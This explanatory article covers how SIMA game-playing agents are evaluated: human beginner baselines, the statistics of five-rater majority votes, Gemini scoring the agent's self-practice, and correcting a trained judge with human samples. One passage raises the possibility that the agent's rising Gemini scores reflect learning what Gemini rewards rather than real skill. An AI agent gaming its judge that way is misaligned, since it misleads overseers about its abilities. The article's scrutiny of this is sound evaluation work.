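The SIMA 2 team recruited beginners to play two games that the agent had not trained on. On first attempts at a sample of tasks, these players succeeded about 32% of the time in the Viking game *ASKA* and 19% in *Minecraft*. Programs judged every task. The players improved so quickly that after two or three tasks they no longer counted as beginners, which limits how much data such a baseline can provide.

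### What five ratings add

Both SIMA teams usually collected five ratings of each recording from different people. If each rater is right 85% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right when at least three of the five are:

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 97.3%.

Three raters would reach 93.9%. The error rate thus falls from 15% with one rater to 6% with three and under 3% with five.

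*SIMA 2* says that the team collected five ratings "to improve precision", but not how it combined them, which affects the scores. With the raters above, if the team takes the majority verdict on each recording before calculating the pass rate, a true 10-point gap between two agents would appear as 9.5 points. If it instead averages all the individual ratings, the gap would appear as 7 points, the same as with one rater per recording, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't change the raters' error rate.

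The 97% holds only if raters make mistakes independently, but an unclear instruction affects all of them. Suppose that the evidence or wording in one recording out of five is so ambiguous that raters can only guess, and that they are right 93.75% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 85% of the time overall, but a majority of five would be right on 99.8% of the clear recordings and only half of the ambiguous ones, or 90% in total. A hundred raters would do no better. If raters lean towards the same wrong reading, as with those who rejected a row because a plant had toppled, extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

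When DeepMind reviewed failed human attempts on the STS, most of the rating errors it found came from rigid standards or ambiguity, so extra votes would probably not have corrected them.

Five ratings also cost five times as much as one. They are easier to justify in commercial games than in the simulated house, because each new game recording occupies a graphics processor and someone has to prepare a saved game for each new task.

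### Gemini as judge and teacher

SIMA 2 could also learn in a new game without people or programmed checks. In *SIMA 2*, one Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The written criteria include whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

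The team wrote the criteria using a small set of recordings that people had compared in pairs, and adjusted the wording until Gemini's scores fitted those preferences. This is only a limited check against human judgement, because a model can score the better of two recordings higher and still set the line between success and failure in the wrong place. The team reports no balanced accuracy against success labels, which would reveal this error.

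In *ASKA*, the initial agent reached a score of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. Gemini gave those scores and had also supplied the training signal, so they can't be used to separate real improvement from learning what Gemini rewards.

Progress in the game is better evidence, because an agent cannot advance just by looking competent on video. In a separate experiment, the team instructed the agent by hand through *ASKA*'s early stages, where each step requires the player to have gathered and built certain things. The agent that had practised got considerably further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

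The team repeated the method in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces video in response to the player's actions. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in other worlds. These worlds have no built-in game rules to confirm the gain and no record of object positions for a program to read, so human raters would be the obvious independent check.

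### Combining a trained judge with a sample of human labels

A team doesn't have to choose one judge for all its recordings. It can run a trained judge on everything, have people label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's pass rate. Let *h* be the pass rate that raters give the sample, *j* the judge's pass rate on the same sample, and *J* its pass rate on all the recordings. The combined estimate is

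θ = *h* + *b*(*J* − *j*),

where *b* is a weight that reflects how closely the judge's verdicts follow the raters'. If the judge passes more of the full set than of the sample, the sample was probably harder than average, and the formula raises the human pass rate accordingly. The judge can be too lenient or too strict without biasing the result much, because the same leniency affects *J* and *j*.

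With a very large set of recordings and a well-chosen *b*, the variance is that of the human sample alone multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the raters'. If both pass the same share of recordings, *r* is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The table shows how many human labels would give the precision of 1,600 independent ones:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Human labels needed |
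|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, new agents on familiar tasks | 85.0% | 816 |
| 2020 evaluation model, best agent | 62.5% | 1,500 |
| Flamingo, new agents on new tasks | 59.3% | 1,545 |

On familiar tasks, Flamingo would have saved about half of the rating work. The 2020 model would have saved only 6%, despite its R² of 0.923 across agents, because correcting one agent's pass rate depends on how well the judge scores individual episodes. The sample that people rate has to include recordings of the agent under test, since a judge's errors on one agent may not match its errors on another.
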